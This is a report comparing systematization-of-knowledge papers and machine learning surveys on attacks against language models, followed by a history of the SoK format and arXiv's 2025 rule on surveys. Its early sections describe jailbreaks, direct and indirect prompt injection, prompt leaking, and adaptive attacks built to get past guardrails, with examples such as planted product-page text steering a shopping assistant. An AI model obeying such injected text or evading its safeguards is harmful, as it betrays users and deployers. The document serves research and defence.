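# Systematization-of-knowledge papers and machine learning surveys on attacks against language models

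## What is being compared: attacks on language models and two kinds of review

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The companies behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini train their models to decline certain requests. Other developers build applications that use the same models to read web pages, documents and messages for users. Attackers can defeat the safety training and subvert the applications with text alone. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safety training or policy forbids. A prompt injection is attacker text that a model follows instead of the instructions from its application or user.

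There is more research on attacks against language models than one person can comfortably read. *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) covers 272 studies in its October 2026 version, so many people who need the field's results will learn them from a review. The two main kinds of review are systematization-of-knowledge (SoK) papers and machine learning surveys. SoK papers follow a format that the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a computer-security conference, introduced in 2010. Machine learning surveys usually appear on arXiv, a public server for papers, whether or not they have been peer reviewed. Developers replace their models quickly, and a review written about last year's models can be wrong about this year's. The question is which kind of review stays useful and correct after the models it describes have been replaced.

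### How a model comes to refuse

A language model first learns from an enormous body of text, which inevitably includes harmful material, according to *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024). Developers therefore train the model further before releasing it, a stage called safety alignment. *JailbreakZoo* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes two methods. The first is to collect prompts, write the answer the model should give to each, and adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behavior) until its answers come close to the written ones. The second is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate the model's outputs, and the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then adjust the language model's parameters to favor outputs that the reward model scores highly, and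 repeat the cycle. If raters give low scores to answers that explain how to build a weapon and high scores to refusals, the model refuses such requests more often.

This procedure gives the model a tendency rather than a rule. The model still produces text one piece at a time, each piece depending on everything before it, so a refusal is only the most likely continuation of some requests, and a different wording can make another continuation more likely. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) write in *A Comprehensive Study of Jailbreak Attack versus Defense for Large Language Models* that the reason particular wordings do this is still disputed. They cite a hypothesis from Wei and colleagues that some requests fall in areas safety training never covered, while others bring the model's training to be helpful into conflict with its training to be safe.

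Developers can also add protection outside the model, using mechanisms that monitor and control its exchanges with users. *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) calls these external mechanisms guardrails. A chatbot may therefore decline a request because the model has learned to or because a filter stopped the exchange, and users can't always tell which.

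### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Suppose a chatbot refuses a user's request for a stream of swear words, then complies when the user rewords the request. That is a jailbreak, even though it harms nobody. The word comes from software, where, according to Jin and colleagues, it meant exploiting a system's flaws to gain privileges that its maker had withheld.

*AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command to the database behind it. A language model takes in the application's instructions, the user's request and the document it is reading as one run of text, and it may act on an instruction anywhere in that text. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a shopper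 using an assistant built into the browser. A dishonest seller plants text or images on a product page that make the assistant more likely to recommend the product.

A jailbreak defeats limits set by the model's developer, while a prompt injection defeats the instructions of the application or its user. In a jailbreak, the attacker is normally the person typing. In a prompt injection, the attacker can type the text in directly (direct injection) or leave it in material that the model will read later (indirect injection), as the seller does. *SoK: PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support bot that is made to recommend a competitor. Praising a rival firm doesn't violate the model's safety training, so this is not a jailbreak, but the company has lost control of its own bot. An attack can also be both, such as when text on a web page leads a model to write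 something its safety training forbids.

Reviews distinguish jailbreaking from prompt injection in different ways. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* defines a jailbreak as passing off a malicious prompt as a benign one, and an injection as passing off user input as a system-level instruction. It divides injection into goal hijacking, which replaces the task the application set, and prompt leaking, which extracts the application's hidden instructions. *SoK: Prompt Hacking of Large Language Models* (2024) treats leaking as a third category beside jailbreaking and injection, and criticizes earlier surveys for conflating the three. Shayegani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a type of attack and breaking a model's alignment as a goal, so one attack can have both labels. They would classify the planted product page under another category, context contamination.

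These differences matter because a reader who compares how many injection attacks two reviews cover may be comparing different sets of attacks. Datasets have the same problem. Damianakis and Psounis count more than twenty public datasets that describe prompt injection in incompatible vocabularies. The distinction by whose rules fail seems the most useful of these because it identifies who has to fix the problem, and this report uses it from here on.

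### The terms behind a success rate

An attacker with black-box access sees only a model's inputs and outputs, as any chatbot customer does. White-box access adds the model's parameters and its gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would alter the output. Anyone who downloads a model with published parameters has white-box access. An attacker can use gradients to search methodically for a damaging input. Shayegani and colleagues explain that an attacker without them can build a stand-in model and hope that what works on it also works on the target. This sometimes succeeds. Yi and colleagues describe a gradient-based attack whose results transferred to ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, whose parameters are not public.

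Some attackers can see the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next piece of text, but not its parameters. Hong and colleagues have a gray-box category between white-box and black-box. Yi and colleagues have only those two categories and classify attacks that use these probabilities as white-box, while acknowledging that such an attacker may lack full white-box information.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts that count as successful, but it can be calculated in more than one way. Xu and colleagues calculate it as the share of harmful questions on which an attack succeeded, and separately report the share of individual queries that succeeded, which they call efficiency. The two figures can differ widely. For example, an attack that works on one in five queries for every question has an ASR of 100% and an efficiency of 20%.

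A judge, which can be a person, a rule or another model, decides whether an attack succeeded. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, observes that almost every paper on jailbreaks and prompt injection reports an ASR based on verdicts from automated judges. Such judges make mistakes. Xu and colleagues trained a small language model to classify responses, and it reached 92% accuracy, against 87.4% for GPT-4. They also added manual checks, which was sensible because at 92% accuracy about one verdict in twelve is wrong, enough to obscure a modest difference between two attacks. Judges can also use more than two categories, and *SoK: Prompt Hacking of Large Language Models* proposes five classes of response.

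Readers can therefore learn little about an attack from its ASR alone. Hong and colleagues treat ASR as a property of the target model, attack, defense, prompt sample and judge together. Changing any of these except the attack may still change the ASR.

The last term is the adaptive attack, one whose designer knows the defense it will face. A new defense can look excellent against a fixed list of old attacks and then fail against the first attacker who studies it. This happened repeatedly with earlier machine learning systems, where Shayegani and colleagues note that new defenses were of limited use against adaptive attacks. For language models, Yi and colleagues describe an attack designed to get past a defense in which a second model screens the first one's output. When Damianakis and Psounis sorted public attack texts by mechanism, they found that adaptive attackers favor mechanisms that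 the curated benchmarks underrepresent.

### SoK papers and descriptive surveys

An SoK paper aims to evaluate existing work as well as organize it. Wang and colleagues, for example, begin by arguing that research on guardrails is fragmented and lacks both a common taxonomy and a comprehensive framework for evaluation. They propose a taxonomy and run experiments on the guardrails themselves.

A descriptive survey lists and groups published methods and reports the published results without re-testing them. Shayegani and colleagues say they "review and organize recent work" on adversarial attacks, partly for newcomers to the subject. Jin and colleagues aim for fine-grained categories, wide coverage and a unified view of attack and defense. Yi and colleagues go a little further by diagramming which defenses work against which attacks, but they base these links on "experiments in other research".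 The results in these surveys come from many groups, which used their own models and judges.

The two kinds of review are clearly defined, but papers' labels don't always match the definitions. Xu and colleagues call their paper a comprehensive survey, yet they ran nine attacks against seven defenses on three models. *Jailbreaking LLMs: A Survey of Attacks, Defenses and Evaluation*, from January 2026, describes itself as a "rigorous systematization". Other papers have "SoK" in the title but no confirmed acceptance at a security venue. Damianakis and Psounis, for example, posted theirs as a preprint with that prefix, and their study labels and clusters attack texts without rerunning the attacks.

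Two of the SoK papers have a confirmed place at the IEEE Symposium, which IEEE describes as the leading forum of its kind since 1980. The guardrail SoK by Wang and colleagues appeared in the proceedings in May 2026. The robustness SoK, on how well models withstand jailbreaks, has an artifact record (a public deposit of its code and materials for evaluation) from the same symposium. Hong and colleagues group both as SoK papers of the 2026 symposium. The comparison also includes a September 2026 SoK on jailbreaks of AI agents, which are models that plan, use tools and act over many steps.

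The table lists the ten reviews by date. It shows no experiments for the three purely descriptive surveys, which agrees with a comparison by Hong and colleagues.

| Review | Date | Venue, if confirmed | Subject | Own experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shayegani and colleagues | October 2023 | None confirmed | Adversarial attacks on text, multimodal and multi-agent systems | No |
| Xu and colleagues, attack-versus-defense study | 2024 | Findings of ACL 2024 (computational linguistics) | Jailbreaks and defenses | Yes: 9 attacks, 7 defenses, 3 models |
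| Jin and colleagues, JailbreakZoo | 2024 | None confirmed | Jailbreaks of language and vision-language models | No |
| Yi and colleagues, Yi survey | July 2024 | None confirmed | Jailbreaks and defenses | No |
| *SoK: Prompt Hacking of Large Language Models* | October 2024 | None confirmed | Jailbreaking, leaking and injection | Yes: a small test |
| Wang and colleagues, guardrail SoK | June 2025 | IEEE Symposium 2026 | Guardrails against jailbreaks | Yes |
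| Hong and colleagues, prompt-security SoK | October 2025, revised to October 2026 | None confirmed | Jailbreaks, defenses and model vulnerabilities | Yes: 20 attacks, 9 defenses, 11 models |
| Robustness SoK | 2026 | IEEE Symposium 2026 | Jailbreaks, defenses and judges | Yes: 13 attacks, 5 defenses |
| Agentic-jailbreak SoK | September 2026 | None confirmed | Jailbreaks of AI agents | Yes |
| Damianakis and Psounis, PIAtlas | October 2026 | None confirmed | How attackers construct prompt injections | Labeling of attack texts; no attacks re-run |

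Type of review is strongly confounded with age here. The purely descriptive surveys date from 2023 and 2024, while the two SoK papers confirmed as symposium papers appeared in its 2026 proceedings. The surveys have had longer to become outdated, so a simple count of outdated claims would favor the SoK papers even if the format did nothing for their quality.

Reviews that run experiments also go out of date. Xu and colleagues tested Llama-2-7b, Vicuna-v1.5-7b and GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106. They left out GPT-4 because preliminary work on GPT-3.5 had already taken 79,314 queries and the same work on GPT-4 would have cost too much. Their success rates are for those three models, which newer ones have long since overtaken. Yi and colleagues ran no experiments, but their claim that readable gradient-based attacks do poorly on well-aligned models is tied to an older model in the same way, because their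 evidence is a top success rate of 35% for one method on Llama-2-chat. Xu and colleagues also use two measures to separate success on a question from success on a try, and that distinction applies to any model.

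## How systematization papers began in computer security and what reviewers ask of them

Computer-security researchers published systematization-of-knowledge (SoK) papers for more than a decade before anyone wrote one about jailbreaks. They created the format because they thought researchers in their field kept forgetting earlier results. The instructions reviewers now follow for SoK papers on language models developed from a 2009 call for papers.

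### The 2008 workshop and the first call

On 17 and 18 November 2008, 43 researchers met in Berkeley, California, to discuss how to put computer security on a stronger scientific footing. *NSF/IARPA/NSA Workshop on the Science of Security*, the report by co-organizer David Evans of the University of Virginia, distinguishes three senses of "science". In the strong sense, science finds universal laws that yield quantitative predictions. In the methodological sense, it means forming hypotheses and running experiments. In the weak sense, it means systematizing and generalizing what people already know. The participants had no consensus on whether system security has universal laws, but they agreed strongly that the field needed more science in the weak sense. Researchers had published many good studies of single vulnerabilities and systems but had made little effort to fit them into a general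 framework.

Evans also records the complaint that security researchers rarely reproduced one another's work, partly because academics gained little by doing so and partly because many experiments were hard to repeat as designed. Security experiments also have to model an adversary, and a real adversary will attack whatever the experimenter assumed. One suggestion was to systematize what researchers know about real attackers and build a standard attacker model from it. Evans was not optimistic about modeling a creative attacker who faces a new design. Testing a jailbreak defense against a fixed list of old attacks raises the same problem.

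*Systematizing Systematization of Knowledge*, a website that indexes SoK papers, traces the format to discussions at the workshop, though the workshop report doesn't propose a new type of paper. A year after the workshop, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy invited SoK papers for its May 2010 conference, with a deadline of 24 November 2009.

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy's *Systematization of Knowledge Frequently Asked Questions* explains why the organizers introduced these papers. People at earlier symposia had complained that the community "seems to lose memory" of past work and produces too many incremental results that don't improve general understanding. Some of them blamed the leading venues, including the symposium itself, for emphasizing novel contributions, which left researchers who made sense of old results with nowhere prominent to publish.

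Evans (2011) gave a similar diagnosis in *A Research Agenda for Scientific Foundations of Security*, a talk from after the format's second year. He argued that researchers were repeating past failures with each new platform and type of vulnerability. Prompt injection, which resembles the much older SQL injection, would fit this description. Evans considered systematization both valuable and achievable if the community had the right incentives.

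The new track offered such an incentive by giving accepted SoK papers a presentation slot at the main conference and a place in the formal proceedings. The program committee (the researchers who select papers) reviewed them alongside research papers and held them to the same standards, except that it emphasized value to the community instead of novelty. SoK papers did not compete with research papers for places. The organizers admitted they couldn't control how hiring and promotion committees would count an SoK paper, but they hoped people would treat it as comparable to an ordinary symposium paper.

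They expected to accept two to four papers, or more if enough submissions were outstanding, and said they would rather accept none than take papers of questionable value. The index lists five SoK papers for 2010, four for 2011 and seven for 2012.

### How the calls changed

In the first call, the organizers said suitable papers could survey a major research area from a useful perspective, provide strong evidence for or against a long-held belief in the field, or evaluate competing solutions to a problem extensively and under realistic conditions. They kept this list in the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy's *Call For Papers* for 2011. It also appears in an undated call reprinted in *IEEE Papers*, a collection of abstracts that runs to 2012. In that call, the organizers also encouraged authors to identify neglected problems and rank them by priority.

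In their call for papers for 2015, the organizers of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy asked for important new insights or compelling evidence, and called surveys without such insights "not appropriate". The 2020 call added another way to qualify, a "convincing, comprehensive new taxonomy" of an established, major research area. In the 2023 call, the organizers warned that they might reject surveys without such insights before giving them a full review. They used the same wording for 2026, the year of the guardrail and robustness SoKs, and for 2027.

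Other venues distinguish SoK papers from surveys differently. For its 2026 Security Symposium, another major conference in the field, USENIX asked for SoK papers that go beyond summarizing, "like in a survey", to analyze existing approaches and identify their gaps and limitations, repeating its wording for the 2025 conference (USENIX, 2024). The IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) invited SoK papers to its first meeting in 2023. It accepted papers that integrate and clarify ideas in an established area and did not explicitly exclude surveys. For 2025, SaTML no longer mentioned taxonomies, but a paper could still qualify by consolidating and clarifying ideas. A well-written descriptive survey could plausibly meet that standard.

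| Call | Surveys | Is a new taxonomy enough? | New evaluations or experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE Symposium, 2010 and 2011 | Suitable if they provide useful perspectives | Not mentioned | A realistic evaluation of competing approaches qualifies |
| IEEE Symposium, 2015 | Not appropriate without new insights | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| IEEE Symposium, 2020 | Not appropriate without new insights | Yes | New research results are not grounds for acceptance |
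| IEEE Symposium, 2023, 2026 and 2027 | As in 2020, with possible rejection before full review | Yes | New research results are not grounds for acceptance |
| SaTML, 2023 | No exclusion | Yes | Not mentioned |
| SaTML, 2025 | No exclusion | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| USENIX Security, 2026 | An SoK must go beyond a summary | Not mentioned | Optional, to replicate and compare earlier solutions |
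| USENIX Security, 2027 | An SoK must go beyond a summary | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

None of these calls requires authors to re-test anything. The IEEE Symposium's first calls listed comparative evaluation as a route to acceptance, but by 2015 they no longer did. Since at least 2020, the symposium has told authors that it will judge an SoK paper on its treatment of existing work and its value to the community, not on any new research results.

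That rule allows authors to re-measure earlier results. An author who reruns published attacks and finds that they fail has compelling evidence against a long-held belief, so the paper still qualifies. Any experiments must bear on earlier work, but a paper can be accepted without them.

USENIX came closest to encouraging re-measurement. Its organizers wrote in the 2026 call that an SoK paper "might also involve new experiments to replicate and compare previous solutions", and they allowed replication papers as a separate submission type. For 2027, they removed the sentence on experiments and stopped taking replication papers. The whole SoK paragraph is shorter in the new call, so the sentence may have been cut in routine editing. Dropping replication papers was deliberate, since the organizers list it among the main changes from the previous year.

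### The spread to other venues

*Other Conferences with SoK Papers*, a page on the same website as the index, lists 29 venues that have adopted the format. The ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security was the earliest, in 2012. The IEEE European Symposium on Security and Privacy and the Privacy Enhancing Technologies Symposium followed in 2016, AsiaCCS (an ACM security conference in Asia) in 2019, and Financial Cryptography and Data Security in 2020. SaTML has accepted SoK papers since its first conference in 2023, and USENIX Security since 2024.

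Some of these dates are approximate. The index of papers covers the European symposium only from 2017 and the privacy symposium only from 2019. The venue list gives 2016 for the USENIX Workshop on Offensive Technologies, but Evans's slides from May 2011 already include SoK papers from that workshop. Early adopters may have tried the format for a year and returned to it later.

Later venues generally copied the idea that an SoK paper must add something. ARES, a security conference that adopted the format in 2020, asked for a new taxonomy, argument or observation and "more than a survey or summary of prior work". The Journal of Systems Research, which began accepting SoK papers in 2022, seems to have the most useful test. Its *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK) Papers* says the analysis should give readers insights that they couldn't get by reading the individual papers.

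The index lists 33 SoK papers for 2024 across five venues, including 12 from the IEEE Symposium. *SoK Papers in IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning* shows that the index has since added NDSS, another security symposium. An author with a review of jailbreaks can therefore choose among many committees with different standards, so acceptance as an SoK paper means somewhat different things at different venues.

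### What authors have done with the format

The best-known designs come from other parts of security. *The quest to replace passwords* (Bonneau, Herley and colleagues, 2012) rates ways of logging in to websites against fixed criteria, which show where a proposed replacement is better than passwords and where it is worse. Someone who invents a login method years later can rate it against the same criteria. An attack success rate doesn't provide a lasting scale like this, because it depends on the model attacked and the judge that decided whether the attack succeeded.

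In *SoK: Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing*, Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024) analyzed the literature on fuzzing, which finds bugs by feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs. They also tried to reproduce published work. A reviewer can tell from reading a paper that it omits a necessary detail or uses a weak comparison, but has to run the code to learn whether the reported improvement appears again.

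The paper closest to the present subject is *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere (and How to Fix It)* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2025), which studies attacks that try to determine whether a given text was in a language model's training data. Meeus and colleagues found a flaw in the test data behind earlier results. Testing such an attack requires some texts that the model trained on and some that it did not. If the two groups also differ in another way, an attack can score well by detecting that difference, and its score then does not measure what the model remembers. A descriptive survey that accurately reported every published score would have repeated the mistake and made it look better supported.

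An earlier SoK paper, *Prudent Practices for Designing Malware Experiments* (Rossow, Dietrich and colleagues, 2012), shows how much a critical review can establish with simple counts. Rossow and colleagues read 36 academic papers from 2006 to 2011 that used data collected by running malware. A quarter of the papers made problematic assumptions about their datasets, and 71% did not describe any security precautions during the experiments, though some researchers may have taken precautions without reporting them. About 40% of the papers came from the six highest-ranked academic security conferences, and the problems occurred there too, so peer review at leading venues had evidently not removed them. Rossow and colleagues turned their findings into guidelines on transparency, realism, correctness and safety.

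In *Peek-a-Boo, I Still See You*, Dyer, Coull and colleagues (2012) ran their own attacks on methods for hiding which website a person visits when the traffic is encrypted but an observer can still see its volume and timing. Earlier researchers had mostly tested one attack against one countermeasure. Dyer and colleagues tested nine known countermeasures and found all nine vulnerable to simple attacks based on coarse features such as total time and bandwidth. Against one of the more complex countermeasures, an observer who knew only the total bandwidth in each direction could tell with 98% accuracy which of two websites a person had visited. Guessing would give 50%, so the countermeasure leaks a great deal of information, although picking one site out of thousands would be harder. The robustness and guardrail SoKs similarly test many defenses under common conditions.

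### Whether the format guarantees criticism

The calls for papers don't make critical evaluation a condition of the SoK label. At the IEEE Symposium, a convincing new taxonomy of an established area can be enough by itself, and authors can build one from published descriptions without checking any reported result. A good taxonomy shows how attacks relate to one another and may be more useful than a hurried experiment, but it doesn't establish whether the attacks work.

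Some early papers were plainly descriptive. *Mobile Security Catching Up?* (Becher, Freiling and colleagues, 2011) describes itself as a survey paper that provides a "concise overview" of mobile network security and attacks. *The Psychology of Security for the Home Computer User* (Howe, Ray and colleagues, 2012) organizes earlier studies of home users under four headings and suggests future work. Both appeared when the symposium probably still welcomed surveys, so they don't prove that its later rule failed.

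Some later papers have both "SoK" and "survey" in their titles. In 2016, a year after the call that declared surveys without insights inappropriate, the IEEE Symposium published *SoK: Everyone Hates Robocalls: A Survey of Techniques against Telephone Spam*. SaTML's first SoK papers, in 2023, included *SoK: Toward Transparent AI: A Survey on Interpreting the Inner Structures of Deep Neural Networks*. Titles alone are not evidence of how critical the papers are, but the two committees did not treat "survey" and "SoK" as opposites. The IEEE rule had never excluded surveys that offer new insight.

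Other early SoK papers contained little review of earlier work. *How Good are Humans at Solving CAPTCHAs?* (Bursztein, Bethard and colleagues, 2010) was mainly a new measurement, in which people were asked to solve more than 318,000 captchas from 21 schemes. Bau, Bursztein and colleagues (2010) tested eight leading web application vulnerability scanners and found that many missed certain stored forms of attack. They chose not to publish comparative data or recommend particular products because they wanted to assess the direction of research rather than individual vendors.

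Strict rules also don't seem necessary for criticism. Meeus and colleagues published their critique of the evidence for membership inference at SaTML in 2025, under the most permissive call in the table. The choice of question and the authors' standards probably matter more than the wording of the call.

Much therefore depends on whether reviewers find a taxonomy "convincing" or a viewpoint "important", and readers can now see some of their reasoning. For 2026, the IEEE Symposium committed to publishing a meta-review of up to 500 words with every accepted paper, stating why the committee accepted it and what concerns remained. Authors can add a reply of the same length. If the authors fix a problem before publication, the committee member overseeing the revision removes that concern from the text, so a short list of concerns may mean either a strong submission or a thorough revision. Readers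 can still check the meta-review for whether the committee valued an SoK paper for its experiments or its taxonomy, whereas preprints come with no comparable document.

Review at this level also takes time, which is a drawback when the subject is language models. Papers for the May 2026 IEEE Symposium were due by 5 June or 13 November 2025, and the committee judged them on what they contained at the deadline. By the time of the conference, the newest results in the reviewed versions were at least six months old, or more than eleven months old for papers from the June round. Authors could post a preprint while they waited, as Wang and colleagues did with the guardrail SoK. If the committee rejected a paper, its authors could not resubmit it to the symposium until a year after the original submission.

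## How surveys reach arXiv, and who may use the label "SoK"

Until the end of October 2025, researchers could upload a finished machine learning survey to arXiv without waiting for a program committee. A volunteer moderator with expertise in the field checked that the survey met basic scholarly standards and belonged in its subject category. This check is not peer review, and moderators don't send authors comments on their work. Once arXiv announced the survey, anyone could read it for free and cite it.

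Authors can also keep revising a survey after posting it on arXiv, adding new attacks and correcting mistakes. arXiv limits replacements to one a week only after the fifth version. Hong and colleagues were still revising their prompt-security SoK a year after they posted it. Some authors, such as Xu and colleagues, also published their surveys at a conference or in a journal.

Posting a survey to arXiv without peer review is fast, and authors can cover as much as they like because no committee judges whether a long list of methods offers enough insight. However, nobody independent has to check whether the survey describes its sources correctly or omits important ones, so readers who want to know must go back to the original papers.

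### The rule of 31 October 2025

On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced that computer-science authors could submit review articles, surveys and position papers (which argue for an opinion) only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. In the announcement, *Attention Authors*, arXiv called this an updated moderation practice. According to 404 Media, a technology news site, arXiv said it was receiving hundreds of review articles every month and that language models had made them easy to produce. arXiv called the low-effort ones "little more than annotated bibliographies". Authors must now send proof of peer review with a survey, but can still post ordinary research papers without it.

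arXiv presented the change as enforcement of an existing policy. As The Decoder, a news site about AI, reports, arXiv said that it had never officially accepted reviews and position papers and that moderators had let them in at their discretion. arXiv's list of content types partly supports this. In January 2026, *Policies for specific content types* did not include review articles among the types arXiv typically accepts, but it did not include them among the types arXiv typically rejects either. The rejected types did include opinion pieces, which are close to position papers.

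*LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Elazar and Antoniak, 2026) calls the announcement a de facto change. That seems right, because moderators used to admit surveys on their own judgment and now ask for a document that a new survey doesn't yet have.

### The evidence on AI-generated surveys

*Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (Lin, Shan and colleagues, 2025) appeared in the month of the announcement. It compares the growing number of surveys to a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which an attacker overwhelms a website with traffic. The researchers collected 10,063 computer-science papers posted from 2020 to 2024 with words such as "survey", "review" or "taxonomy" in their titles. The number rose every year, and the growth sped up around 2022 and 2023. An automated detector rated the later surveys as more likely to be machine-written. Over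 time, more people posted over three surveys in a month with at most one collaborator.

Lin and colleagues also found signs of duplication. More than five reviews of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools, appeared within about a month. Among ten recent surveys of one machine learning topic, any two shared 60–70% of their references on average, compared with less than 40% for pre-2022 surveys of similar topics.

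The timing fits the spread of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, but none of these measures proves that a machine wrote a particular survey. Independent surveys of the same topic will share many references if the topic has a few papers that everyone cites, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the overlap is not definitive proof. Detector scores were also rising before ChatGPT. One of the two extra detectors Lin and colleagues tried recorded a 23% increase from 2020 to 2021, compared with 31% from 2022 to 2023.

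Lin and colleagues propose "dynamic live surveys" as an alternative to static ones. Software would add new results within hours, experts would correct and interpret them, and readers could cite dated snapshots. For a subject like jailbreaks, this would deal with outdated reviews more directly than a peer-review requirement does, but only while experts maintained the survey.

Elazar and Antoniak tested arXiv's reasoning more directly. They used a language model to separate reviews, including position papers, from other papers by title and abstract, then ran two detectors of machine-written text on the abstracts. Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged 43.3% of computer-science reviews from 2025 and 23.3% of other papers, up from 7.4% and 2.7% in 2023. The second method, Alpha, uses the adjectives in a group of papers to estimate how much of the group is machine-written. After a correction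 for false alarms on pre-ChatGPT papers, its estimates for 2025 were 28.2% for reviews and 18.9% for other papers.

AI-generated text is more common in reviews, as arXiv said. But authors post far more research papers than reviews, and Elazar and Antoniak estimate that AI-generated non-reviews outnumber AI-generated reviews by almost six to one. A rule aimed only at reviews therefore misses most AI-generated papers.

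Judging papers by their abstracts also exaggerates the problem. When Elazar and Antoniak ran Pangram on the full text of 430 papers with flagged abstracts, it flagged only 57.9% of them, and about half of the reviews. Many authors probably had a model write or polish the abstract but wrote much of the paper themselves.

Elazar and Antoniak examined ten computer-science subcategories and found the highest share of AI-generated reviews in Cryptography and Security, at 31% by Alpha and 25% by Pangram. Computation and Language had the lowest, at 22% and 11%. They couldn't explain the result for security. Jailbreak research overlaps both fields, so these figures don't give a rate for jailbreak surveys.

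### Objections to the rule

The rule affects some fields much more than others. Elazar and Antoniak classified 49.2% of papers in Computers and Society as reviews, compared with 15.2% in Cryptography and Security and 2.4% in Computer Vision. The share was 59.7% among papers with the topic label "safety research", which may cover more than AI safety.

Another objection is that the rule burdens early-career authors. A doctoral student who has spent months reading about prompt injection can no longer post a survey on arXiv and have others cite it while a journal considers it. By the time the journal decides, the survey may be out of date. This objection is plausible, but there is little evidence on which authors the rule affects most. Elazar and Antoniak looked up authors' publication records in OpenAlex, an online catalog of research, but found errors in nine of the 20 author profiles they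 checked, so they attached strong caveats to their results on authors.

The old practice also favored known researchers, whose reviews arXiv accepted when they were of academic interest, according to 404 Media. Unknown students and professors now face the same formal requirement, though professors probably find it easier to meet.

Authors can still post their surveys elsewhere. The Stanford Digital Repository invites Stanford authors to deposit reviews that arXiv will no longer take, and immediately gives each one a permanent identifier. Researchers can then cite the paper, but may be less likely to find it there than on arXiv.

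*AI-Augmented Research* (2026) makes a theoretical objection, using a model of a summary that adopts the majority view of the papers it covers. Suppose an AI system gives a wrong answer and a share $s$ of papers repeats it. The remaining papers are careful and reach the right answer with probability $q$. Reviewers accept papers that disagree with the AI with probability $r$. The summary is then correct if

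$$s < 1 - \frac{1}{q(1+r)}.$$

If careful papers are right 80% of the time and reviewers accept every dissenting paper, the summary stays correct until 37.5% of papers copy the AI. If reviewers accept only half of the dissenting papers, the limit falls to about 17%. An open preprint server avoids this loss because it keeps the papers that reviewers would reject, and requiring peer review brings the loss back. This objection has limited force against arXiv's actual rule, which requires peer review only for surveys and position papers, so researchers can still post dissenting experiments without it.

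### What changed in 2026

Submissions to arXiv kept growing after the rule. Gault (2026) reports that arXiv received 20,569 papers in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. New authors needed only an academic email address until January 2026, when arXiv began requiring an endorsement from an existing author. In October, arXiv limited each author to two new papers a month.

In May, arXiv had also announced one-year bans for authors who submit AI-generated text without checking it. Moderators need clear evidence, such as invented references or leftover chatbot instructions, according to ETV Bharat (2026). After the ban, these authors must get any paper through peer review before posting it, the same condition arXiv applies to every computer-science survey.

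Contaldi (2026) directed an AI agent's analysis of arXiv's submission counts. From December 2025 to September 2026, submissions outside computer science were 17% above their earlier trend, while those in computer science were only 5.5% above theirs. Submissions in Computation and Language were still growing but were 21% below trend. The rule on reviews may have contributed, but it probably can't explain most of that shortfall. Elazar and Antoniak classified only 9.4% of papers in that category as reviews, so losing all of them would explain less than half of it.

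Neither study shows how many surveys the rule has kept off arXiv. Contaldi compares fields rather than types of paper, and Elazar and Antoniak collected their data in December 2025, only weeks after the announcement. The number of surveys that moderators turned away would be the most useful figure, but Elazar and Antoniak asked for data on submissions that never appeared and did not get it.

### Whether the rule covers SoK papers

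arXiv's rule applies to reviews, surveys and position papers, and neither the rule nor the list of content types mentions SoK papers. Whether an SoK paper needs prior peer review therefore seems to depend on whether a moderator considers it a review. A contact at arXiv told Elazar and Antoniak that the initial filter uses only the title and abstract, and that a human moderator makes the final decision on flagged papers. An abstract that reports new tests of 13 attacks looks like a research paper, while one that offers a taxonomy of earlier work looks like a review.

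Titles are a poor guide to whether a paper is a survey. The keyword search that Lin and colleagues used would count *SoK: Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains*, a 2023 IEEE Symposium paper, as a survey, but it would miss the guardrail SoK, whose title contains none of their example keywords.

SoK papers on language models have continued to appear on arXiv, including the agentic-jailbreak SoK and PIAtlas in September and October 2026, neither with a confirmed acceptance. Moderators may have treated both as research because they report new work of their own. Or the authors may have sent arXiv proof of an acceptance that isn't public yet. The two papers therefore suggest, but don't prove, that the rule allows some unreviewed SoKs. The prompt-security SoK isn't evidence either way because Hong and colleagues posted its first version before the announcement.

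If moderators do treat experiments as the dividing line, authors have a new reason to include some. They might re-test more published claims, or just add small experiments to get a survey past moderation.

### What the SoK label leaves open

Authors don't need anyone's permission to put "SoK" in a title. *SoK: A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) has the prefix, although its title suggests a test of two families of models rather than a review of a research area. It is not among the 13 papers that *Systematizing Systematization of Knowledge* lists for 2025, but that index covers only some of the venues that publish SoK papers, so a committee may still have accepted it. Conversely, *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) systematizes its subject without "SoK" in its title.

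Papers accepted as systematizations don't always have the prefix either. None of the seven IEEE Symposium papers in the index for 2012 has it, while all five for 2013 do. NDSS, which began taking SoK papers in 2026, leaves the choice to authors. Evans's *SoK Papers in NDSS* lists four papers for that year but leaves out any without the prefix.

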